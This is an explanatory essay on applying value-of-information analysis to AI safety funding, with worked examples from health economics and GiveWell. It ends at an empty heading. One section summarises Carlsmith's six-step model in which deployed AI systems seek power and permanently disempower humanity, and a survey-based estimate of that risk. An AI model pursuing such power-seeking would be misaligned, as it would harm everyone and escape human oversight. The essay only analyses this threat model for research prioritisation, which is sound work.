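# Why value-of-information analysis is hard to apply to AI safety grantmaking

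## What does a value-of-information calculation need to know?

Value-of-information analysis estimates what a piece of research is worth before anyone carries it out. It treats research as an aid to a later decision and values it by the expected improvement in that decision. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed it for businesses that wanted to maximise profit, as Glynn, Gc and colleagues recount in *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence*. Health economists later adapted it to help decide which clinical trials to fund, and the charity evaluator GiveWell uses a simple version for global health.

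AI safety grantmaking is philanthropic funding of research, policy work and training meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Grantmakers are unsure which work helps most and could spend part of their budget on finding out. Value-of-information analysis is designed for this situation, but funders in this field seldom attempt it.

AI safety funders now have a good deal of money to allocate. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives expected totals for the other funders that year: $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million from Longview Philanthropy,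 about $100 million each from Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, $64 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $45 million from Lightcone Commons. All thirteen rows of the bulletin's table add up to a little over $1.8 billion. That total is rough because many entries are guesses from public statements, some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and Macroscopic's figure is a ceiling on all its giving, including animal welfare.

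### A funder with $10 million

Suppose a funder has $10 million and two options, each of which would use all of it. Option A yields 100 units of good for certain. Option B yields 180 units if its approach works and nothing if it fails. The funder's prior (its estimate before any research) is that B has a 50% chance of working, so B's expected value is 90 units. If the funder wants to maximize expected good and has to choose today, it picks A and gets 100 units.

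If the funder could learn whether B works before choosing, half the time it would learn that B works, switch to B and get 180 units. The other half, it would stay with A and get 100. The average is 140 units, which is 40 more than it would expect from choosing without that information. Those 40 units are the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). At A's rate of ten units per million dollars, 40 units would cost $4 million, so that is the most that any research for this decision could be worth.

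Real studies are sometimes wrong, so suppose the funder can commission one that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not B works. A favourable result raises the probability that B works from 50% to 80% and B's expected yield from 90 to 144, so the funder picks B. An unfavourable result lowers them to 20% and 36, so the funder stays with A, which yields 100. The two results are equally likely beforehand, so the expected yield with the study is 122, the average of 144 and 100. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain over choosing A without the study, which is 22 units, or $2.2 million at A's rate.

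The other 18 units are lost because the study is sometimes wrong. Four times in ten, B works and the study correctly favours it, which gains the funder 80 units over A, or 32 on average. One time in ten, B fails but the study favours it, and the funder loses A's 100 units, or 10 on average. One time in ten, B works but the study misses it, so the funder forgoes the 80-unit gain, which accounts for the remaining 8 units.

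If the study costs $500,000, the funder's net gain is $1.7 million. This figure values the study's cost at what the same money would have bought through A. If the cost has to come out of the original $10 million, and both options shrink in proportion, the most the funder should pay for the study falls from $2.2 million to about $1.8 million, because each dollar spent on it can't go to whichever option the funder chooses.

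The value drops quickly as the study gets less reliable, to 13 units at 70% accuracy and 4 at 60%. At 55%, a favourable result raises B's expected yield only to 99, still short of A's 100. The funder would pick A whatever the result, so the study has no value to this funder even though it provides some evidence about B.

### The general formulas

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives a compact statement of the general case. Let *a* stand for an option and θ for everything uncertain that affects the outcome. NB is the net benefit of an option: the amount of good it does, multiplied by what one unit of good is worth, minus its cost. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over the decision-maker's probabilities. Then

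$$\mathrm{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathrm{NB}_a(\theta)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{NB}_a(\theta)\right]$$

The two halves differ only in the order of the operations. In the left half, the decision-maker learns θ and takes the best option for that value, and the formula averages the results over the possible values of θ. In the right half, the decision-maker has to choose the option with the best average without learning θ. In the example, the left half is 140 and the right half is 100.

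Research rarely resolves everything at once. The expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, is the gain from learning one quantity φ exactly while the rest stays uncertain:

$$\mathrm{EVPPI}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\{\mathrm{NB}_a(\theta)\mid\phi\}\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{NB}_a(\theta)\right]$$

Suppose the funder is also a little unsure about A, which might yield 95 or 105 units with equal chance. Learning A's yield is worth nothing, because A beats B's average of 90 either way. Learning whether B works is still worth 40 units. A funder with research money should therefore spend all of it on studying B, even though both options are uncertain.

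For a particular study of design *d*, which will produce data *Y*, the value is

$$\mathrm{EVSI}(d) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\{\mathrm{NB}_a(\theta)\mid Y_d\}\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{NB}_a(\theta)\right]$$

and the expected net benefit of sampling, or ENBS, subtracts what the study costs:

$$\mathrm{ENBS}(d) = \mathrm{EVSI}(d) - C(d)$$

These four are the standard measures in health economics, and *Value of information analytical methods* (Rothery, Strong and Koffijberg, 2020) gives the field's guidance on computing them. Simulation is the easiest place to start. The analyst draws a value for every uncertain quantity, runs the model, and records how much better the best option for that draw would have done than the one the decision-maker would currently choose. The average of that difference over thousands of draws is the EVPI. The EVPPI and EVSI used to require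 a second simulation nested inside the first. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) shows how to estimate both from a single set of draws by regression, and provides the software. Computation is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for anyone who has a model to run.

Every average in the formulas uses one agreed set of probabilities. Iskandar points out that this set is used both to rank the options today and to determine how likely each possible finding is. If several sets are defensible, there may be no single best option to start from and no single value for the research.

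### Research that cannot change the choice

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the role of the decision with a model of air pollution and strokes. The decision-maker will adopt a policy to cut transport emissions only if it is expected to avert more than 500 stroke cases, a threshold that represents the policy's costs. With transport emissions halved in the model, the average estimate is 375 cases averted a year, with a 95% interval from about 120 to 800, so on present evidence the decision-maker does not adopt the policy.

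If better research put the true figure at 130, that would be a large correction to the estimate, but it wouldn't change the decision, since the policy was not going ahead anyway. A true figure of 700 would reverse the decision and gain 200 cases beyond the bar. Only the part of the distribution above 500 contributes to the value of the research. For a policy that currently clears the bar, the value comes from the part below 500, where research would show that the policy should be dropped.

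*Setting research priorities in Global Health* (Woods, Rothery and colleagues, 2018) calls the value at which the best choice switches the "trigger point". Its procedure is to find the trigger point, estimate the probability that the true value lies beyond it, and weight the gains there by their probability. If nobody finds the trigger point plausible, the paper advises against doing the research. For the $10 million funder, the trigger point is a 56% probability that B works, since 100 is about 56% of 180.

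A good study can be useless if the funder's initial estimate is far from the trigger point. Suppose the funder gives B only a 10% chance of working. Perfect information is still worth 8 units, because the funder would have a 10% chance of gaining 80. But a favourable result from the 80%-accurate study raises B's chance only to about 31%, well below 56%, so the funder stays with A. EVPI can therefore rule out a study that would cost more than the EVPI, but a positive EVPI doesn't show that any affordable study is worth running.

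A careful study on an important subject has zero value in this calculation if the decision-maker would have done the same thing regardless. This can seem harsh, partly because the calculation looks at one decision at a time. Woods and colleagues note that the same evidence may inform several decisions, as disease surveillance does for both prevention and treatment, and that the analyst can then add up the values. But each must be a decision that somebody will actually make, with its own options and its own trigger point. The analyst can't count a study's general usefulness to the field without specifying who would do what differently.

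This kind of research seems likely to be valuable in AI safety. The EA Forum's reference entry *Value of information* (2022) notes that information tends to be worth more when a decision-maker's beliefs are less resilient, because new evidence is then more likely to change them. Few funders have less data behind their beliefs than those who work on AI risk. Whether they can quantify the value of more information depends on the inputs to the calculation.

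### Where health economists get the inputs

Glynn and colleagues work through a real application to fund a trial. The trial would compare the standard rehabilitation programme after surgery on torn shoulder tendons with one that starts earlier and that patients direct themselves. The outcome is a questionnaire score for pain and disability from 0 to 100, where lower is better. A pilot study had found the new programme 5.5 points better on average, but the 95% interval ran from 19.8 points better to 8.7 points worse. Glynn and colleagues fit a normal curve to that interval and get a 22% chance that the new programme, which a doctor would choose on present evidence, is actually worse than the standard one.

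About 9,000 people a year have the operation. Averaged over the 78% of cases where the choice is right and the 22% where it is wrong, the uncertainty accounts for 8,584 points a year among these patients, a little under one point each. Glynn and colleagues assume that the answer would stay useful for 20 years, discount future years at 3.5%, and get a total of 123,467 points. The trial would take 4.5 years to report, and patients treated in the meantime cannot benefit from it, which reduces the total to 87,727. The trial would cost about £1.8 million, or £21 for each point avoided. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the trial.

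That £21 is a best case, because the calculation assumes the trial would settle the question completely. The 20 years are a judgement too. Glynn and colleagues say there is no empirical evidence on how fast practice in shoulder rehabilitation changes, and they suggest trying shorter periods. Still, a reader who doubts either number can change it and redo the sum in a minute. Most of the other numbers come from a pilot study, a patient count or a budget.

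The shoulder calculation lacks a way to tell whether £21 a point is cheap. To judge that, the analyst needs a unit that applies across diseases and a price for it. The usual unit in Britain is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses new medicines for the health service, and since April 2026 it has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The government sets that range and independent committees apply it. When NICE recommends a treatment, health bodies have to fund it, normally within three months. A trial that changes a committee's decision therefore changes what patients receive, and the analyst can describe in advance how that would happen.

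Where no official price exists, Woods and colleagues derive one from what the money would otherwise do. Their unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In their illustration with two countries, the health service can avert a DALY for $200 in the first and $500 in the second. Research would avert 1,150 DALYs across four groups of patients, but hosting it would divert local staff and money from care that would have averted 125, leaving a net 1,025. One of the four groups ends up worse off, because better decisions avert 20 DALYs in that group and the diversion adds 50. If the research costs $1 million, spending the same money on ordinary care in the first country would avert 5,000 DALYs, nearly five times the research's net total. A funder free to spend the money on care should therefore turn the research down, even though it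 does some good. Pricing the $10 million funder's study at A's rate applies the same method on a smaller scale.

Health economists can also account for considerations that the main outcome leaves out. If a new treatment costs more or has worse side effects, Glynn and colleagues let the analyst set a minimum clinical difference, the margin by which the treatment must win before anyone would want to adopt it. When there are no data on an important quantity, both they and Woods and colleagues use formal methods for eliciting experts' judgements. Value-of-information analysis can therefore tolerate some guesswork. In the shoulder case, how long the evidence would last was a guess, but most of the other eight inputs had been measured or could be looked up.

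Even in medicine, the calculation is not routine. A 2022 scoping review, *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, found that more than two thirds of the approaches trial networks and research funders used to set priorities were interpretive, relying on discussion and consensus among clinicians and patients. Only a small proportion were quantitative. Analysts who do use the method often stop before estimating the value of a specific study. A 2026 systematic review, *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, found no studies that reported an EVSI or an ENBS, the two measures a funder could use to judge whether a specific study is worth its price. Glynn and colleagues blame the time it takes to build and check a full model, which funders on fixed timetables don't have; their own calculation is a deliberate shortcut. Health economics shows that the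 inputs can be obtained, but it is weaker evidence that busy funders will obtain them.

### The inputs an AI safety funder would need

AI safety funders now commonly make $10 million decisions, often quickly. Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. To be useful, a study must finish before the money goes out or inform a later decision of the same kind. Someone also needs time to commission and read it, and Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its growth. The shoulder trial could take 4.5 years because surgeons will still be repairing shoulders in 2040 and can use the results. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, which would leave much less time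 for a study's findings to improve enough decisions to justify its cost.

To repeat the $10 million calculation for a real grant, a funder would have to supply five things:

1. **Options.** There must be at least two specific uses of the same money, with an honest answer to which one the funder would choose today. Without a current choice there is nothing for research to improve on.
2. **An outcome model.** This is a set of equations or a decision tree that turns each option, in each state of the world, into an amount of good or harm. The 100, the 180 and the 0 all come from here, and they have to be in the same unit.
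3. **Probabilities.** The funder needs a prior for each state of the world, and also error rates for the study: how often it would favour B when B fails, and how often it would miss B when B works.
4. **A decision-maker with a budget.** Somebody has to be free to move the money when the result comes in. The size of the budget sets the scale of the gain, and the next-best use of the money sets the price at which to compare the gain with the study's cost.
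5. **The study's chance of changing the choice.** This follows from the other four when they are available. It is also the easiest to get wrong by intuition, since a study can move the funder's beliefs a long way and still leave them on the same side of the trigger point.

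## How does a global health funder make the calculation?

GiveWell recommends grants to health and poverty programmes in low-income countries, and it funds research when it expects the results to improve later grants. In 2025 it made 18 research grants, worth about $39 million, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26*. About $10 million a year goes to new randomised trials. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) describes the calculation that GiveWell uses as one input in deciding whether to fund these trials.

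### A $2 million study

Brown's slides accompanying the paper, *How does research affect philanthropy?*, work through an example. GiveWell measures good in "units of value", where one unit is the good done by doubling one person's consumption for a year. Its benchmark at the time was GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in extreme poverty. GiveWell estimated that GiveDirectly produced 0.003355 units per dollar, or one unit for about $298. A programme at "10x cash" does ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly.

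The study in the example costs $2 million. GiveWell sees a 30% chance that the results will lead it to give the programme $10 million a year for ten years. In that case, it expects the programme to be worth 11 times cash. The money would otherwise go to something worth 10 times cash, so each redirected dollar adds value equal to 1 times cash, or 0.003355 units.

Redirecting $10 million therefore gains about 34,000 units a year. There is a 70% chance that nothing changes, so the expected gain is about 10,000 units a year. Brown gives the present value over ten years as about 82,000 units. Brown does not state the discount rate, but the 4% used in GiveWell's other models reproduces the figure. Dividing 82,000 units by $2 million gives 0.041 units per dollar, or about 12 times cash.

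The whole estimate fits on one line, with money in millions of dollars:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 10 \times 8.11 \times (11-10)}{2} \approx 12.2$$

The 8.11 is today's value of $1 a year for ten years at a 4% discount rate. The 0.003355 cancels out, so for this calculation GiveWell needs to know how programmes compare with one another, but not how much good a dollar of cash does.

At 12 times cash, the study is a slightly better use of the $2 million than the alternative, at 10 times cash. Its expected benefit equals what about $2.4 million would achieve through the alternative, so the net gain is about $0.4 million. The study is worth far less than the $100 million it could influence, which Brown calls the "size of the prize", because most of that money would have done nearly as much good without the study.

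This is a shortcut to the EVSI. GiveWell estimates the chance of a change and the gain from it directly, without deriving them from a prior and the study's error rates. That saves a lot of modelling, but the two guesses can be inconsistent with what GiveWell already believes. An analyst can check this by hand, because the possible later estimates have to average out to the current one. If GiveWell now puts the programme at 8 times cash and sees a 30% chance of moving up to 11, the other results must leave it at about 6.7 on average. Someone who knows the study design can judge whether the study could plausibly separate those two cases.

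### How much the answer depends on the guesses

The table shows how the study's value, in multiples of cash, changes with the chance of a positive result and with the programme's estimated value after a positive result. The other inputs are the same as in Brown's example.

| Chance of a positive result | Programme at 10.5x | Programme at 11x | Programme at 12x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
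| 20% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 30% | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 40% | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The study has to be worth at least 10 times cash to justify funding. If the programme is worth 11 times cash, the study misses that threshold when the chance of a positive result is below about 25%. If the chance is 30%, the study misses it when the programme is worth less than about 10.8 times cash. If GiveWell redirected the money for five years instead of ten, the study would be worth 6.7 times cash.

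GiveWell's estimates are not precise enough to support these margins. GiveWell (2026) describes its cost-effectiveness figures as extremely rough and says it relies heavily on other factors, such as track record, when two organisations' estimates are close. A result of 12 against a bar of 10 therefore shows little more than that the study is a reasonable candidate. The calculation is more useful for distinguishing a study worth 2 times cash from one worth 30 times cash.

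### A trial of eyeglasses

GiveWell's model for an actual trial has more branches. In May 2024, GiveWell recommended up to $4.8 million for the trial described in *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine — RCT of Eyeglass Provision*. The trial gives eyeglasses to working-age adults in India and Kenya who have trouble seeing close up, and measures the effect on household consumption and quality of life. Another funder is contributing $1 million, so GiveWell compares the value of the trial with its own $3.8 million.

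GiveWell already estimated that eyeglasses were 11 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash. If its bar (the minimum cost-effectiveness it will fund) stayed at 10 times cash, it thought it had a 70% chance of funding them even without a trial. The trial could therefore raise or lower its spending on eyeglasses. A good result would add about $10 million a year to what GiveWell expected to spend, and a bad one would free about $24 million a year for something better. GiveWell gives each of these changes a 20% chance and no change a 60% chance. About 70% of the trial's estimated value comes from the possibility of a bad result, because that would move more money.

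GiveWell repeats the calculation for funding bars of 8, 10 and 12 times cash, since it doesn't know how much money it will raise, and gets a weighted average of 14. It then subtracts 20% for the risk that the trial's result is misleading and 10% for the chance that someone else would have paid for the trial, and adds 20% for the effect on other funders and researchers. These three adjustments, all of them assumptions, bring the final figure to 13 times cash.

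The spreadsheet also seems to count one input twice. A good result adds only $10 million a year, 30% of a $34 million programme, because GiveWell would probably have funded eyeglasses anyway. GiveWell then multiplies the roughly 67% chance of a good result by the same 30% to get the 20% chance of a change. It treats the bad result in a similar way. Using the input once would double the estimate to about 28 times cash before the adjustments. The trial cleared the bar either way, so the correction would not have changed this decision.

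### Studies that moved money

New Incentives gives caregivers in northern Nigeria small cash payments for having their infants vaccinated. GiveWell spent $4 million on a trial that ran across 167 clinics from 2017 to 2020. Brown reports that uptake rose by 14 percentage points for the measles vaccine, 16 for the tuberculosis vaccine and 21 for the combined "penta" vaccine. The effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times GiveWell's previous best guess. GiveWell has since put more than $100 million into the programme.

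The trial's value depends on what that $100 million would have done otherwise. When the large grants began in 2020, GiveWell estimated that New Incentives was about 11 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. If the alternative was 10 times as cost-effective as cash, moving $100 million to New Incentives gained as much as giving the alternative an extra $10 million. The full cost was also more than $4 million. GiveWell's *New Incentives — General Support (November 2017)* records another $5.9 million to run the programme during the trial, although that money paid for vaccinations as well as evidence. On these figures, the trial roughly paid for itself or did somewhat better. The gain later grew because the programme became cheaper per child, which the trial had not measured. According to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), the cost per child enrolled fell from about $39 to $18, which roughly doubled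 the programme's cost-effectiveness.

In the case of No Lean Season, a trial lowered GiveWell's estimate of a programme's cost-effectiveness. The programme made interest-free loans to poor rural households in Bangladesh so that someone could travel to find work in the months before the harvest. GiveWell named it a top charity in late 2017, estimating from three smaller trials that it was about five times as cost-effective as cash transfers. It also put $250,000 towards a trial of the programme at scale, which found no effect on migration in 2017. According to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* (2018), GiveWell had expected the programme to produce 80% of the extra migration seen in the most successful version tested earlier. After the trial, it cut that figure to 40%, which halved the estimated cost-effectiveness, and removed the programme from its list of top charities.

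Brown says that without the trial, GiveWell would probably have directed $5 million a year to No Lean Season. Suppose the money went instead to a programme that really was five times as cost-effective as cash transfers. Moving a single year's $5 million would then do as much additional good as giving the better programme an extra $2.5 million, which is ten times what GiveWell had put towards the trial. Other funders paid for part of the research, so GiveWell's return looks better than the return on the whole trial.

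In 2019 GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight $474,374 to ask about 2,000 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana how they would trade off saving lives against raising incomes. GiveWell needs such "moral weights" to compare a malaria programme with a cash programme. At the time, it valued averting the death of a child under five at 47 units and the death of anyone older at 85. One of the survey's methods gave 143 and 118 respectively, and another gave 318 and 167. GiveWell moved both weights to 100, partly because of the survey and partly because of other arguments for valuing health more highly.

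About 38% of respondents chose saving children's lives over any number of cash transfers, up to $10 million, and GiveWell (2020) said it did not really trust the survey results as a coherent picture of people's preferences. GiveWell's *New research on moral weights* adds that the new weights had no major impact on its recommended funding for 2019. The survey was therefore worth little for that year's decision, even though it had helped to double an important number. Its value has to come from later years, when the weights affect every comparison between programmes that save lives and programmes that raise incomes.

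Brown picked examples in which research had mattered. If 30% is a typical chance of a positive update, most such studies don't change where money goes, and a few successes can't show whether GiveWell's probabilities are accurate. Its published forecasts could eventually show whether they are. For example, before the survey, GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* (2019) gave a 35% chance that the survey would lead at least four staff members to change one of their weights by 25% or more.

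### Information with almost no value

Nolan (2022), in *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly*, asked what it would be worth to know exactly how cost-effective GiveDirectly is when choosing among the charities GiveWell recommends. Nolan found that the research would be worth its cost only if the decision involved 7 trillion times as much money as the research did. GiveDirectly's cost-effectiveness was uncertain, but the other charities had to be at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly to be recommended. Almost none of the values Nolan considered plausible would have put GiveDirectly ahead, so the research would almost never have changed the funder's choice.

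A commenter objected that this confuses confidence within a model with confidence in the model. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong and GiveDirectly is really twice as good as the best alternative, the decision would need to be only 1,000 times as large as the cost of the research, not 7 trillion times. The 7 trillion figure mostly reflects how thin Nolan made the tail of a distribution.

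Nolan's practical conclusion has held up better. In 2024 GiveWell reassessed GiveDirectly's main programme and raised its estimate, a much-studied number, to three or four times the earlier figure. GiveDirectly reported that the increase did not change GiveWell's recommendations.

It did change which research was worth doing next. GiveWell's bar for programmes that raise incomes is now 6 times its benchmark (which is close to the old value of cash), so an improved version of GiveDirectly's programme could plausibly meet it. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) describes a $4.6 million grant to test three variations. GiveWell values the option to expand them at 12 times the benchmark, after taking off a third because GiveDirectly might have found the money elsewhere. It puts the chance of funding the Malawi version afterwards at 60%,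 because that pilot is part of a randomised trial. The chances are 40% in Mozambique and 25% in Uganda, where weaker study designs may not give GiveWell enough confidence to spend much more.

Information is also worth more when several options have similar estimated value. Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao replaced the single figures in GiveWell's models of five charities with probability distributions and ran the kind of simulation described in the previous section. They found that perfect information about all five would be worth at most 11.3% of GiveWell's budget. They recommend spending about a tenth of that, since no real study removes all uncertainty. The tenth is only a rule of thumb, though, and the 80%-accurate study in the earlier example was worth more than half of the EVPI.

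The 11.3% is uncertain. Nolan and colleagues modelled each charity separately, so a single draw could value a child's life differently at two charities, which creates differences that research could never find. They suggest adjusting the figure downwards for this. They also left out the possibility that the models are wrong.

### What GiveWell has to work with

When GiveWell commissions a trial, it can move money in response to the results because it controls a large budget. Donors let GiveWell decide how to allocate about 95% of the $616 million it raised in 2025, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). In AI safety, several large funders make separate decisions, so a funder that pays for a study may control only a small part of the money that the study could usefully redirect.

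GiveWell also has a common unit for comparing grants, although it took work to make even two global health funders' estimates comparable. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) uses a "fudge factor" of 1.6 to translate between GiveWell's estimates and Coefficient Giving's. For a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants, which include more speculative work on policy and research, the two organisations' estimates differed by a factor of about three. Both organisations were counting health and income, whereas AI safety funders have no agreed unit for comparing a technical research grant with a fellowship for policy staff.

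The benchmark, about 0.003 units per dollar, lets GiveWell compare the value of a study with that of its next-best grant on the same scale. An AI safety funder can easily find out what a study costs, but how much risk reduction the same money would have bought elsewhere is much harder to estimate. Without that estimate, the funder can't tell whether the study is a good use of the money.

Finally, GiveWell usually gets a study's results while they can still affect its funding decision. The New Incentives trial took under three years, and GiveWell expects first results from a current malaria trial in 2027, in time for new grants to reach children in 2028 or 2029. These trials measure vaccination, migration or illness in the people the programme is meant to help. Coefficient Giving, which funds both global health and AI safety, says that GiveWell has relatively strong feedback loops and that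 empirical evidence that will change decisions is harder to get in some of Coefficient Giving's other areas. An AI safety funder can find out within a few years whether a grantee published papers or trained researchers, but to value that information it must also model how those outputs affect the risk of catastrophe.

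## Is there an agreed model of how AI safety research changes outcomes?

There is no agreed model of how AI safety research changes outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the field's technical foundations, describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as still mainly qualitative and therefore hard to use for prioritizing safety measures. Analysts disagree about both the values of the key quantities and how the scenarios fit together.

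An outcome model for AI safety needs two links. The first runs from the state of the world to the chance of catastrophe. If alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) turns out to be hard, for example, how likely is a disaster? The second runs from a grant to a change in that chance. Let θ be the state of the world, as before, and let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*₀(θ) without the grant and *p*ₐ(θ) with it, then the good that grant *a* does is

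$$B_a(\theta) = L\,[\,p_0(\theta) - p_a(\theta)\,]$$

Barrett's model of asteroid strikes and nuclear war, which a later section covers, has both links. Most models of AI risk supply only *p*₀.

The lack of an agreed model is a serious gap for a funder who wants to estimate the value of research. Suppose two grants cost the same, and grant A removes 1% of whatever risk there is while grant B removes 2%. B is twice as good whether the risk is 2% or 40%, so a study that measured the risk perfectly would be worth nothing to a funder choosing between them. The study might help a funder choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, because how much good either grant does compared with nets depends on the size of the risk. But to help a funder choose among AI safety grants, research has to inform estimates of how much each grant would change outcomes.

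### Six steps to catastrophe

The best-known attempt at the first link is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could gain by controlling people. It breaks catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. The last column, which is not in the original, shows how much the total risk falls if that step's probability drops by one percentage point.

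| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Fall in total risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 0.08 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 0.06 |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.13 |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 0.08 |
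| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 0.13 |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 0.05 |

The six numbers multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith calls the estimate highly unstable. It moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations seemed salient, and using low or high values for every step gave results from 1% to 40%. By May 2022 the overall estimate had risen above 10%. The number for the first step is also dated. Coefficient Giving now thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and setting that step to 100% while leaving the others unchanged gives about 8%.

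The tree helps a funder compare steps. Cutting the probability of the third step by one percentage point lowers the total risk about as much as the same cut to the fifth, and more than the same cut to any other. But Carlsmith sets aside the question of which interventions could lower the risk, so the model gives no estimate of how far a grant would lower any step's probability. A $10 million research programme might lower the third step's probability by a whole point or by a thousandth of one.

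### Forty-two people and six steps

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, applied the standard tools of that field to this tree in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% once someone builds artificial general intelligence, and considered any estimate below 3% enough to change its plans.

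Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey used a variant of Carlsmith's steps that took the invention of artificial general intelligence as given, dropped the 2070 deadline and separated deliberate misuse from loss of control. Bates picked a respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to explain why nobody has detected alien civilisations. Bates's headline estimate of the risk was 1.6%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

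The results cluster at the low end because the probabilities are multiplied. One low probability makes the whole product low, and a high one can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%. Suppose there are two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four equally likely combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are 9% or less, but the average is 25%, the same as if each step had a probability of 50%. Uncertainty about the steps therefore lowers the typical risk without changing the average.

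An expected-value calculation needs the ordinary average, because a world with an 81% risk contributes 81 times as much expected harm as a world with a 1% risk. Bates's 1.6% is instead a geometric mean of odds, which is found by converting the probability in each of 5,000 worlds to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability. Some forecasters prefer this method for pooling opinions, and Bates cared more about the spread of results than about any single summary. But the ordinary average of the same worlds was 9.65%, so a funder who used 1.6% to calculate the expected loss would understate it by a factor of six.

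### Testing the result

Picking answers at random treats the steps as unrelated. A commenter on the essay imagined one person who gives 10% for every step and another who gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers step by step, most of the 64 possible combinations match neither person's view. All but one include at least one 10%, and the average falls below 3%.

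The real respondents were less extreme, but the method still made a large difference. These are the figures that the same survey produced:

| How the answers were combined | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One direct question about the overall risk (geometric mean of odds) | 23.2% |
| Pooled answer for each step, then multiplied | 18.7% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, then averaged | 17.3% |
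| Answers mixed at random, ordinary average | 9.65% |
| Answers mixed at random without the top and bottom 10% for each step, geometric mean of odds | about 7% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Mixing people's answers nearly halved the ordinary average. Dropping the most extreme answers multiplied the headline figure by about four, so a few very low answers had greatly reduced it.

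Except for the answer to the direct question, all of these figures also depend on a single structure. Bates searched for models that assign numbers to the steps leading to catastrophe and found eleven, which were Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. In all of them, several things have to go wrong in a row for catastrophe to happen. Nate Soares, a researcher who is much more worried about AI, has argued instead that catastrophe is the default and several things have to go right to prevent it. If six things must go right and each has an 80% chance, the risk of catastrophe is 74%. Uncertainty then skews the result towards catastrophe, because a single low probability makes survival unlikely. The large share of safe worlds therefore reflects which outcome the analyst chose to break into steps. Carlsmith had warned about a milder form of this problem, noting that adding steps tends to lower the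 total probability and that a catastrophe could happen without all six of his steps.

A 2023 follow-up essay by Bates tested the structure of Carlsmith's tree, which has no dates, by turning it into a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and unrelated disasters such as a pandemic. With the step probabilities held at the survey averages and only the dates varying, the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The respondents' median date was in the mid-2050s for catastrophe and 2060 for a solution to alignment. A model that uses only these medians ignores the answers, about a fifth of the total, that put the solution first.

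One structural change thus cut the estimated risk by almost a third, even though the probability of each step stayed the same. An EVPI calculated with the original tree would not have reflected this, because it covers only uncertainty about the quantities in that tree.

The race also makes the model slightly more relevant to a funder's choices, since some policy grants aim to delay AGI. Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Bates estimates that each year of delay lowers the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, but doubts that the model is sophisticated enough to support that figure. The model is less useful for research grants because its solution to alignment arrives with the passage of time, so it has no way to include the effect of a grant to alignment researchers. Bates acknowledges that money or expertise could be the real constraint.

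### Is it worth trillions to know which world this is?

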